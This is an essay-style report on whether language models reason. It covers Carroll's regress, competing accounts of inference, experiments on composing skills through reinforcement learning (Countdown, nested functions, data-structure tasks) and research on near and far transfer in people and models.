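Valaris and Marcus keep the taking condition but drop the idea that reasoners follow rules. According to Valaris, a rule such as "if you may believe p and 'if p then q', you may believe q" is not about Socrates or his mortality, so anyone who consults it to conclude that Socrates is mortal has to apply it to the case, and applying it is the kind of step the rule was meant to explain. He proposes that reasoners think about the world and what their commitments leave possible in it, instead of following rules about their own attitudes.

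Marcus, in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, argues that the taking requires no thought beyond the premises themselves. Nobody who understands "it's raining and it's not raining" can believe it, because understanding it includes seeing that it can't be true. In the same way, he argues, someone who understands the premises of a simple inference and has them in mind together sees what follows. He allows that people can hold contradictory beliefs when they don't bring them together, like a professor who reads that school is cancelled, is annoyed about losing a day of writing, and goes on packing her children's lunches. Marcus rejects an older objection from Barry Stroud that no particular belief is ever necessary for having a concept.

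These accounts may well avoid Carroll's regress, but they still require the reasoner to start with something. On Marcus's account, a thinker has to understand "if" before she can reason with it, and she can't have reached all of that understanding by reasoning. Her capacity to understand takes the place of what others describe as a rule in operation.

### What the regress proves

Because of the regress, a reasoner must already have some way of getting from one thought to the next. Every reasoner therefore relies at some level on methods it did not work out for itself, so this is no objection to a language model or a pupil.

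The regress shows only that a reasoner can't have reached all of its rules by reasoning. It may still have reasoned its way to some of the rules it now applies automatically, as when a student follows a proof of a rule and later uses the rule without thinking.

It also leaves open where the starting rules come from. Evolution could have put them into a brain, a programmer could have written them into a machine, or training could have produced them by a process that is not itself reasoning. The number of rules a reasoner needs is also left open. A small fixed stock might be enough to build any number of procedures, which matters for the view that invention means adding to a library. And running rules without consulting them isn't enough for reasoning, since Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a giant table, runs its lookup procedure in the same way.

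Most importantly, the four levels remain distinct even if every reasoner relies on rules it did not reason its way to, because a reasoner can still arrive at a procedure that is new to it. The child who discovers the "undo" method for herself relies on arithmetic, her understanding of the words and some ability to draw conclusions, and she may not have reasoned her way to any of these. But she has gained a new method, unlike a classmate who used the one the teacher had taught him.

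So the reply to Chollet that people also rely on learned rules removes an objection to language models, but it leaves open whether a model can compose or invent.

### Do language models infer?

Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that whether language models can make inferences depends heavily on the account of inference. If inference requires beliefs and an appreciation of how they support one another, the case that models can do it is tenuous, because it is controversial whether they have beliefs at all. If inference requires only the right kind of computation, there is increasingly suggestive evidence that models can do it.

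In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) starts from what the models can do. When asked what happens to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, GPT-4o worked out which way the table would tilt and what gravity would do. Rothschild argues that even a model that answered by reproducing a passage from its training text would have to choose the right passage, which is itself a hard inference problem. In this report's terms, he counts retrieval as inference except for the crudest kind of recall, where the question and answer appeared together in the training text as a single sequence.

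One can object that a task may require inference that the solver does not itself perform. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) gives the example of sight. The visual system has to infer the shapes of objects from ambiguous light, yet nobody would say that a person infers whenever she sees. The taking condition rests on the same distinction, which matters for whether to hold someone responsible for a mistake, but much less for predicting which problems a system can solve.

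Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum give a less demanding account, which depends on whether a rule is built into the architecture of a mind. They count a transition between representations as an inference if the representations have parts, as a sentence has words, and the transition happens because those parts fit a formal rule, with nothing else intervening. For example, a mind with one such rule built in moves from "F(X)" and "if F(X), then G(X)" to "G(X)", whatever F and G stand for. The thinker doesn't have to endorse the step or have any view about it.

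A rule is "built in" here if it would describe every transition within its scope when the system made no performance errors. It need not be inborn, and even a mind that often slips can have it. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes a slip an error rather than the correct application of some other rule. This question arises in practice when a model fails at long additions, and one can't answer it from the score alone.

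The evidence is mixed on whether transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, meet this standard. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers don't bind values to variables, which a rule about any F and G requires. Millière and Buckner cite a newer experiment in which a transformer trained on small symbolic programs first relied on shallow shortcuts, then learned a general mechanism for following chains of variable assignments, whatever the variables and values. So training can apparently teach a network a rule like this that it did not start with, though this network learned from made-up programs and not from ordinary text.

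Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. An association, in their sense, doesn't respond to reasons. A man who vomits after eating lutefisk will still feel sick at the smell after he learns that his fish had been poisoned. The link will weaken only if he repeatedly smells lutefisk without getting sick, or together with something pleasant. They argue that developers change models in the same way. Further pretraining weakens one continuation by presenting others, and human raters' scores act somewhat like rewards or punishments for outputs.

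They acknowledge that conversation is their hardest case, but they don't count it as rational influence either. Yet if a user tells a model that the keys are not in the jacket, it can revise its conclusion at once, without retraining, and the man with the lutefisk can't do anything like that. The way training changes a network also seems a poor guide to what the network does afterwards, since pupils whose teachers drill them in long division with marks and repetition end up applying a rule.

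The sharpest disagreement is about chain of thought. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, argue that asking a model to think step by step merely constrains it to imitate the form of reasoning in its training text. They say true reasoning requires combining known concepts in new ways, manipulating abstract symbols, understanding causes, staying consistent, and generalizing to problems with a different structure. They predict that a model that can add three-digit numbers by imitating how digits are carried would probably fail in a radically unfamiliar symbolic system, because it can't derive the system's rules from first principles.

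They offer no experiments. Carroll's regress shows that nobody can derive rules from first principles if that means relying on no prior rule. If it means working out an unfamiliar system with the abilities one already has, people can do it, and the prediction is meaningful. The ARC-AGI-3 games test something close to this, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on them count against the prediction, at least for recent models.

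Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that the models imitate people thinking aloud, but deny that this disqualifies them from reasoning. A model can test the lines of thought it writes, find mistakes and try again, so it can gain information from its own words, which a parrot can't do. For some activities, a good enough imitation is the real thing. This is true of addition, since simulating it gives the actual sum, but not of storms. Kempt and Lavie still expect this kind of reasoning to be brittle, because the models lack common sense and experience of the world. They also doubt that a system whose output depends on probabilities can reason deductively, but a process involving chance can still write a valid proof.

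Neither side can settle the matter from the written steps alone. A model that writes "subtract 5 from both sides" has written down the rule, as Achilles kept doing with his. What it does next depends on the rules operating in the network, and so does whether it would do the same with other numbers and in other notation. A pupil's next line likewise depends on more than what she has copied from the board.

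## The view that reasoning is the composition of known procedures

Every reasoner uses some rules that it did not arrive at by reasoning, as Carroll's regress shows. A reasoner can still solve many problems with a few rules if it can combine them, and the composition view holds that reasoning consists of combining them. On this view, a pupil is reasoning when she solves a pair of simultaneous equations by combining substitution with the method for solving an equation in one unknown, even though a teacher taught her both.

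*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, makes the best-known argument in this area, which is about thought and language. It points out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn used the term systematicity for the way the ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have others made of the same parts. If people learned thoughts one at a time, like sentences from a phrasebook, we would expect some people to be able to think the first thought but not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that thoughts have parts and that the mind handles a thought according to how its parts fit together.

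Their target was neural networks. One can train a network to handle both sentences or only the first, so the network's design doesn't explain why the two abilities go together in people. The argument is about what would explain systematicity, so a trained network could still be systematic. Researchers have mostly treated it as an empirical challenge, training networks on some combinations and testing them on others. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni did this in their 2018 paper *Generalization without Systematicity*, using recurrent networks, an older type than the transformer.

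### More combinations than training can cover

Suppose a model has 1,000 skills. There are 499,500 possible pairs of these skills and about 41 billion possible sets of four. A billion training passages that each showed a different set of four would cover 2.4% of those sets. The real share could be higher, because real training sets are larger and one passage may use more than four skills. But there are about 1.4 quadrillion sets of six, and ordinary text often repeats the common combinations.

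*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) counts sequences of steps, where order matters and a skill can repeat. N skills and T steps give N^T sequences. With a thousand skills and four steps, that is a trillion, too many to train a model on each one separately. When a model succeeds on combinations that researchers kept out of its training, it must be using what it learned from the individual skills or from similar combinations.

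In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) gave a mathematical reason to expect such success. They start from the scaling laws, the observed regularities in how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as the model and its training data grow, and statistically link those errors to competence in the basic skills the text requires. They conclude that competence in combinations of several skills should appear at about the same scale as competence in single skills. This is surprising because a thousand skills can form billions of combinations, which one would expect to require far more data. Roughly, if most text mixes skills, a model can't keep getting better at predicting text while failing whenever skills are combined.

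The theory deliberately does not address how a network does the combining. It also concerns average competence over a large amount of text, which does not guarantee success on a long calculation where one mistake makes the answer wrong.

### What composing takes beyond the parts

To solve the earlier pair of equations, 2x + 3y = 12 and x − y = 1, someone who knows substitution and the method for ax + b = c still has to choose substitution as the first move, then simplify the result into the form the second method needs. She must also remember that x = y + 1 while solving for y, because she will need it to find x. She can fail at any of these steps even if she is good at both methods.

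He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, represent such a solution as a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second needs the first one's output. They distinguish three levels:

- Level I is a chain that repeats one skill, such as inserting one number after another into a sorted structure. The solver has to stay correct for many steps.
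- Level II is a chain of different skills, such as insertions mixed with deletions. The solver also has to switch between them and pass each result on in a usable form.
- Level III is a graph that branches and merges. The solver also has to retrieve results from several earlier steps and bring them together.

A short problem can have a demanding structure. The pair of equations is at Level III because x = y + 1 is used in both the substitution and the final step.

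### Practising the parts and practising the whole

He and colleagues used this framework to test whether a model trained on individual steps learns to do tasks that combine them. Their tasks involve data structures, ways of storing items in a computer, such as a list or a sorted tree. In a single-step task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting positions from 0, and answer [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed task, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

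One copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was trained with RL on single steps only, and a second copy on composed tasks only. Both were rewarded for correct final answers. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. The first copy usually got better at single steps but gained little on composed tasks. The second improved greatly on composed tasks and was about as good at single steps as the first. Two other models showed the same pattern on Level II tasks.

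The gap was widest at Level III, where the model had to split a list into ever smaller pieces, summarise each piece and merge the summaries. Both copies were nearly perfect at the separate operations. On the full task, the performance of the copy trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero as the lists grew. The other copy did much better, though it also declined sharply.

Although both copies had the same number of training updates, the second got more practice per problem because each composed problem contained several operations. The extra practice probably doesn't explain the result, since the first copy was just as good at the single operations and still couldn't combine them.

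Part of the explanation is that errors add up. He and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that

probability of a wrong final answer ≤ C × (error rate on single steps),

where C is at least the number of steps. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the bound can't be lower than 20%. (If the slips were independent, the true figure would be about 18%.) C grows when the chain produces situations that were rare in single-step practice, such as a deletion from a tree that several earlier deletions have reshaped. At Level III, the model may also have to choose which branch to work on next. That choice never comes up in single-step practice, so the bound then promises nothing at all.

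A model that rarely fails at composed tasks must also rarely fail at the single-step tasks they begin with, because an error in the first step normally spoils the final answer. These results show why skill at single steps doesn't guarantee skill at composed tasks, but they don't show that transfer has to fail.

He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a small trial on a more practical task, in which a model turns a user's request into one or more calls to outside programs. Training on composed tasks helped only modestly when the test needed an operation that the model had not practised, such as splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension. Composition extends what a solver can do with the operations it has, but the solver must acquire those operations in some other way.

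### Nested functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that a model can learn to combine functions it has never seen together. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or by collapsing repeated letters into one. They gave the functions meaningless names like "func_16" so that a model couldn't guess what each one did. The order of the functions often matters. Collapsing the repeats in "noon" and then removing the vowels gives "nn", but removing the vowels first gives "n".

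The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned each function separately by imitating correct worked solutions. In a second stage, the prompts gave only the functions' names. Some copies of the model were trained with reinforcement learning on single functions and others on nested pairs. The test used only functions left out of these pairs, so every combination in it was new.

RL on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but its accuracy stayed below 25% on nested pairs and was near zero on three or more nested functions. RL on pairs raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although the training included nothing longer than a pair. Training a copy of the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs hardly helped with longer chains.

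RL on pairs also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. On problems with three functions, the copies without this training mostly ignored part of the nesting or misread it. After the training, the model no longer ignored the nesting, and 55% of its answers were wrong only because it misapplied a single function. On problems with five functions, its lead over the first-stage model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts.

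This is good evidence that training can produce something like systematicity in a network, but it covers only part of what composition requires. The solver is told which functions to apply and in what order, as in most of the tasks of He and colleagues. It has to carry results from step to step, but it doesn't have to choose the steps.

### Finding the arrangement oneself

In Countdown, the solver makes that choice. The solver gets a few numbers and has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them, using each number exactly once. If the numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target is 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

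Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, draw each solution as a tree, with the last operation at the top and the two expressions it combines below it. Replacing the numbers with letters leaves a pattern, such as A/B + C, and solutions that differ only in the order of a sum count as the same pattern. This lets the researchers distinguish a model's ability to solve longer problems than it practised from its ability to solve problems of familiar length that need a new arrangement. They argue that studies like Yuan's measure only the first ability. That seems a little harsh, because the pairs in Yuan's test were new combinations of familiar length, but the higher scores on three and four functions do concern longer problems.

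Park and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles. To test the models on new arrangements, they removed the pattern A/B + C and every four-number pattern built on it from the training puzzles. The smallest model still learned to use the removed patterns, first A/B + C and then the four-number patterns.

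Before RL, the model could already write expressions with these patterns, but it very rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them. RL mostly improved its ability to identify when a pattern would work, even though it had not practised on any puzzle with that pattern as the answer. Choosing a pattern is a large part of composing, so this supports the composition view.

The models remained unreliable on some arrangements of operations. One way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8/(3 − 8/3), which has the pattern A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues call such trees right-heavy, because most of the calculation is to the right of the main operation. The table below shows what share of the models' four-number expressions were correct when the main operation was division or subtraction.

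| Main operation | Numbers on each side | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 3 and 1 (left-heavy) | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division | 2 and 2 (balanced) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division | 1 and 3 (right-heavy) | 61% | 76% | 80% |
| Subtraction | 3 and 1 (left-heavy) | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction | 2 and 2 (balanced) | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction | 1 and 3 (right-heavy) | 73% | 76% | 86% |

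Their explanation is that a model writes from left to right, so it must commit to "8 divided by" before it has written the hard part. An experiment with a different notation supported this. But models that learned the task by imitating solutions didn't have the difficulty, so the order of writing can't be the whole cause, and the way RL rewards early successes probably matters too. The difference also shrinks as models get larger. In the largest model, it is small for division, and for subtraction the model does slightly better on right-heavy expressions than on left-heavy ones.

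Mathematical proofs show a hint of the same tendency. Park and colleagues looked at proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which writes proofs for a computer to check. Right-heavy proofs made up 35% of the examples it was trained to imitate and 29% of those it wrote for the same problems after RL. The comparison is approximate because the pre-RL model was not available.

Yuan and colleagues also used Countdown to test whether practice in nesting functions helps with an unrelated task. One model learned to solve Countdown puzzles with two numbers, then practiced nesting string functions through RL, with no further Countdown training. It solved 35% of puzzles with three numbers, compared with about 17% without the RL and 20% with RL on single functions. A model with the same practice in nesting but no Countdown training failed completely. So some of what the model learned about combining functions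 carried over to Countdown, but only if it could already solve the simpler puzzles.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

He and Yuan varied the training in similar ways and got similar results, though their conclusions can sound opposed, one being that composition transfers poorly and the other that models learn it. In both studies, practising combinations improved composition a lot, while practising the parts alone did little. In *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical skills, models trained by RL on separate skills likewise made only limited gains on problems that needed both.

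Studies disagree about whether RL can start composition. Yuan's model had seen no nested string functions before RL, yet *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL on chains of three to five parts achieved nothing unless the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, go further. From experiments in which models wrote small programs, they conclude that fine-tuning gives models the ability to compose and that RL maintains this ability without increasing the depth of composition. A handful of examples was enough if they had no shortcut solution, while ten times as many with shortcuts had no effect.

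Depth may explain part of this. RL can only reward attempts that succeed. Yuan and colleagues began training with pairs, the easiest combinations, and drew 16 attempts per problem. If a model solves a pair one time in ten, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds. If it solves a five-part chain one time in a thousand, the chance is under 2%, so RL rarely has a success to reward. Starting the RL in *Select and Improve* with two-part problems could test this explanation.

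What counts as having seen composition before also matters. Llama's pretraining text surely contained many nested functions, even if not these. Ordinary mathematics problems have several steps too, so practising them isn't like practising isolated parts. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built harder problems by chaining two existing ones. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The chained version calls this sum X, sets Y = X − 6, and replaces a number in the second problem with Y. Two small models scored 15 to 20 percentage points lower on chained problems than on the originals. One was a version of the other with additional RL on ordinary problems, which had raised its score by 2.3 points on the originals and 6.6 on the chained problems.

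Training on chained problems worked better still, and it also improved scores on ordinary tests. A model with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) averaged 31.4% over six benchmarks after RL on chained problems, compared with 28.1% after RL on the original ones. A model with 30 billion parameters averaged 39.7% and 29.2%, respectively.

Error accumulation explains only some of the failures. If a model applied each of Yuan's functions correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 73% of problems with three nested functions right. Even at 80% per function, it would get about half right. The trained model got about 30%, probably because the intermediate strings were unlike the ones it had practised on, which had 3 to 10 letters. Several of the functions double the length of a string or scatter extra characters through it. In the terms of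 He and colleagues, C was large, so the model was worse at the same skill in the middle of a chain.

### Letting a program carry the results

If unfamiliar intermediate situations are the problem, one remedy is to keep them out of the model's input. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, try to do this with the harness, the software around the model. A common kind of harness feeds the whole history of a task back to the model at every step, so in a long task the input soon becomes unlike any in the model's training. Their Recursive Language Model keeps the long text outside the prompt. The main model writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh language model call and combines the answers. Each call then gets a short, familiar kind of input, even if the whole task is new.

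The researchers trained a model with RL on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often scored higher than the recursive system in training, but its gains carried over poorly to the long tasks. The recursive system learned more slowly, and its scores on long tasks closely followed its scores on short ones. It also transferred best between subjects. After learning to sort questions by type, it could use the same plan to separate spam from other messages. The researchers then trained another model, with 27 billion parameters, on artificial tasks for this harness, and it improved by 26.9% on average over eight difficult benchmarks.

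The program handles two of the hard parts of composing procedures by storing the intermediate results and passing them on in the right form. The main model still chooses the arrangement when it writes the program, though sometimes there is little to choose. A program that searches a graph, for example, works on a graph of any size, so the model can reuse the procedure it learned on the short task for the longer one without a new arrangement.

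### Is composing just another procedure?

A critic could say the same about Yuan's result. The model may have learned from the pairs to work out the innermost function and then apply the next one to the result. This is a procedure because it gives the right answer for a class of problems, so a model given a new pair of functions would be retrieving it.

A defender can accept this description. Any solver that regularly combines procedures successfully must have some way of doing so, as we would expect from the regress. The method for solving ax + b = c applies to no more equations after its owner learns to collapse repeated letters, but the procedure for nesting works on other procedures, so its reach grows with the repertoire. A solver with 1,000 functions that learns one more can immediately nest at least 2,000 new ordered pairs without having practised any of them.

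This answer works well when the problem specifies the arrangement. Countdown problems don't, and no procedure as simple as the one for nesting picks out A/(B − C/D) from the other expression trees. A solver could find it by trying many trees or by noticing that the puzzle resembles one it has solved before, and we can't tell which from a correct answer alone.

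## The view that there are only degrees of distance from what was learned

A solver may reach 8/(3 − 8/3) because the puzzle reminds her of one she has solved before, and the resemblance can be close or faint. On the graded view, retrieving a method and reasoning differ only in how far the problem is from what the solver has learned, and success becomes less likely as that distance grows. Applying a stored method to new numbers covers a short distance, combining two methods a longer one, and inventing a method a longer one still. This would explain why the boundaries between the four levels are blurred.

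Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying earlier learning to a new problem. Transfer is near when the new problem resembles the ones in the original learning, and far when it hardly resembles them. More than a century of research on transfer in people gives some idea of what we can fairly expect of a language model.

### Identical elements

In 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the belief, then common among teachers, that training the mind on one subject strengthens it for others. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they were much more accurate. They then guessed the areas of other figures without correction. Their skill carried over only in part, and for all but one of the people it carried over better to figures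 shaped like the ones they had practised on.

Even judging neighbouring sizes seemed to involve partly separate skills. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 and 3.1 for areas of 42. A single difference like this could be luck, since it rests on ten guesses at each size, but Thorndike and Woodworth calculated that chance could not explain the differences in four of the six series they examined.

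They concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements. For example, someone who discovers that she tends to guess too low can correct for this with any shape. They also came very close to the graded view by inferring that the benefit shrinks as the material changes, until none is left.

Thorndike and Woodworth identified the elements shared by two tasks only after the fact. When a person judged a triangle by comparing it with a rectangle of known size, the two researchers counted the thought of the rectangle as a shared element. One can probably find such an element whenever transfer occurs, so the theory predicts little unless somebody lists the elements beforehand.

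### The radiation problem

The best-known experiments on far transfer use a problem by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong enough to destroy tissue only where they meet.

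Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first gave some participants a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he divides his army into small groups that arrive along different roads at the same time. The researchers told these participants that the story might contain hints, and 76% then proposed the converging-rays solution, at least in part, compared with 8% of those who had read no story.

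A third group read about a general with the same army, fortress and roads, who divides his troops in the same way but to stage a parade that will impress a dictator. The solution was the same almost word for word, but the general's problem no longer resembled the doctor's, and only 49% of this group proposed the rays. This is good evidence that transfer comes in degrees.

Most of the transfer disappears without the hint to use the fortress story. As Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarise the findings, about 10% of people solve the problem unaided and about 30% solve it after reading the story, but roughly another 50% solve it once told to use the story. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the 1980 experiment and again found that the hint helped. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) write that people use analogies without prompting much less often when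 the two problems come from different fields and look different.

About 80 people in a hundred can use the general's method on the tumour, but some 50 of those don't think of doing so, although they read about it minutes earlier. Those 50 know the procedure and can run it, but they fail at the other half of retrieval, which is recognising that the problem is of the right type. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that researchers compare groups with and without a hint to study this step.

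A hint doesn't remove every difficulty. One participant read a version in which the general gets in by a single unguarded road. She noticed the analogy and matched up most of its parts, working out that the doctor would need an open way to the tumour. But she couldn't think of one, because some healthy tissue would always be in the way.

A language model that fails on a reworded problem may be in the same position as any of these people, so its failure alone doesn't show that it lacks the procedure. A fairer test would also check whether the model succeeds when told which method to use.

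### Nine dimensions, and what training does for the mind

"Far" covers many differences at once. In 2002, the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci separated nine of them. Three concern what a person transfers:

- how general the learned skill is, from a fixed routine to a broad principle
- whether one looks for a gain in speed, in accuracy or in the choice of approach
- whether the person only has to carry the skill out or must also recall it and recognise that it applies

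The other six concern the situation, which can differ in subject matter, place, time elapsed, purpose, social setting, and form (for example, writing an answer rather than building something).

In the radiation experiments, the new problem is far from what was learned on only one of the six dimensions. The subject changes from war to medicine, but participants stay in the same room, only a few minutes pass, and the same experimenter gives them both tasks on paper. Most people still miss the connection. The hint changes none of these conditions, except that people no longer have to recognise for themselves that the story applies.

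Barnett and Ceci's list of dimensions makes it harder to speak of a single distance from what was learned. Nobody knows how many weeks of delay equal a change of subject, so we can safely call one test further than another only if it is further on at least one dimension and no nearer on any other.

Research on brain training has found little evidence of far transfer in people. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working-memory training, which exercises the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People improved on other memory tasks, but showed no convincing improvement in reasoning tests, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with control groups that had also done some activity. In 2019, Sala and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses and found that the average effect on distant skills was zero after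 correcting for placebo effects and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

These failures differ from those with the radiation problem because memory training doesn't teach a method for arithmetic, so the people trained had none to recognise. Supporters of the training hoped, much as Thorndike's opponents had, that exercise would strengthen a general capacity.

If failing at far transfer means that language models don't reason, then most undergraduates with the fortress story fresh in their minds don't reason either. One could say that the students just weren't reasoning at that moment. But then people only sometimes manage far transfer, and we can't claim that it separates them from models without testing both at the same distance from what they have learned. Such a test is difficult to arrange, because a model that has read much of the internet has already learned material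 close to many problems that are far from anything a student knows.

### Far by which measure?

The chief objection to the view is that, as described so far, it relies on an intuitive sense of how alike two problems are. Any two problems are alike in some respects and different in others, so their distance depends on how one describes them. The view needs a measure of distance fixed in advance, because a researcher who decides afterwards which problems were far can call every failure far and every success near, and then no result could count against the view.

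Several measures of distance from what was learned are possible, and they give different results even for school algebra. Suppose a pupil has learned to solve 3x + 5 = 2 by subtracting 5 and dividing by 3. The table compares three new problems with this one.

| New problem | Symbols in common | Steps in common, in order | Change to the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7x + 4 = 18 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 2 | none |
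| "Treble a number, add five, and you get two" | none | 2 of 2 | none, after translation |
| 3(x + 5) = 2 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 2 | swap the steps |

The first measure is surface overlap, here the proportion of symbols appearing in either problem that appear in both. By this measure, 3(x + 5) = 2 is the nearest of the three, since only the brackets are new. But the learned method fails only on this problem. Subtracting 5 and then dividing by 3 gives −1, and the right answer is −13/3.

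Counting shared steps corrects this. The worded problem now lies at no distance at all, since it is the original equation in English. The bracketed one lies further off because it needs the division first. (If one ignores the order of the steps, it too lies at no distance, so even this measure requires a decision.)

A third measure, closely related to Chollet's generalization difficulty, is the length of the shortest program that turns the old method into the new one. For 7x + 4 = 18 the program is empty. For 3(x + 5) = 2 it is "swap the two steps", which takes one instruction in a programming language with a swap command and more in a language without one. Changing the language alters the length by no more than a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for programs of a million symbols, but it can easily matter more than everything else when the method has two steps.

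The worded problem is hard to place on this measure. The solver can use the learned method unchanged but must first turn the English into an equation, and a program for that would be very long. Its length should count only if the solver can't already read word problems, so distance, like the four levels, is relative to the solver's repertoire.

Measuring distance by program length also allows it to differ by direction, whereas surface overlap is the same both ways. A pupil who knows only how to solve x + b = c must add the step "divide by a" to solve ax + b = c. A pupil who knows the method for ax + b = c can already solve x + b = c, because it is the case where a is 1.

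There may be no single right measure of distance from what was learned, because it would have to predict both whether people think of a method and whether the method works. Wording apparently affects whether they think of it. Students in Koedinger and Nathan's study worked backwards far more often on story problems than on bare equations, though the steps were the same. Whether the method works depends on the steps the new problem shares with problems people have already learned to solve.

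### Varying the distance for language models

In 2023, Wu and colleagues varied the distance from what was learned by changing one assumption of a familiar task, for example by using an imaginary version of Python that counts from 1. Studies from 2026 vary this distance in other ways.

Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked three models to design finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a limited number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. A textbook exercise is to build one that accepts strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a. All three models managed this, but they all failed when the researchers changed "third-to-last" to "fourth-to-last" and added the constraint that bb must not come before any a.

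The full test had 90 problems with published solutions and 180 that the researchers had made up and could not find anywhere. The last column of the table gives the results on the new problems when the model was prompted to try four standard ways of building an automaton.

| Model | Published problems | New problems | New problems, methods named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% | 24.1% |
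| Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning | 89.5% | 59.1% | — |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% | 54.0% |

(Grok often ran out of time with the longer prompt.) Shelat and colleagues conclude that the gap between the first two columns is due only to a failure to generalize. This seems too strong, because the new problems are also harder. Moving from the third-to-last letter to the fourth-to-last doubles the number of states an automaton needs, from 8 to 16, even without added constraints. The researchers rate 74 of the 180 new problems as hard, in most cases because the solution has at least 13 states.

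The number of steps alone can cause a drop like this. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) wrote out an arithmetic procedure in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recognise or invent one. Average accuracy across 15 models still fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures.

The way the new automata problems were made also gives reason to doubt that they are far away. Shelat and colleagues generated 120 of them as regular expressions (formulas that describe a set of strings), and textbooks give a mechanical procedure for turning any such formula into an automaton. The models knew the theory well enough to answer all 50 questions about it. Measured by shared steps, then, these problems are at no distance from what the models had learned. The researchers report that the models could carry out the procedure on moderately complex formulas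 but failed when the intermediate results grew large.

Gemini rose from 29% to 54% when the prompt named the methods, which resembles the effect of the hint about the fortress. The comparison is loose because the longer prompt also made the model do more work. GPT-5.1 hardly benefited.

A better way to keep difficulty constant is to pose the same problems in different forms. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) does this with plans whose steps can overlap. Suppose chopping vegetables takes 10 minutes, boiling pasta takes 12, and mixing them takes 3. With enough cooks, the meal takes 15 minutes, the length of the slowest chain of steps. The paper presents such problems in three forms that the same algorithm can solve: plain language, a graph showing which steps must come before others, and Python code with its input.

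They trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on one form of the problem and tested them on every form. All four training methods, including RL, produced large gains on the practised form but no reliable gains on the others. A small model trained on graphs did not recognise the graph in a worded plan and added up all the times, which would give 25 minutes for the pasta example.

The practice with graphs still helped, however. When the 1.5-billion model trained on graphs for 40 steps and then on plain language for another 40, it solved 78.2% of the worded problems. With all 80 steps on plain language, it solved 69.8%. It had evidently learned something from the graphs that it could use on the worded plans, but only after some practice in recognizing the graph problems in them. Training on code first didn't help, although code has the same underlying steps as the graphs.

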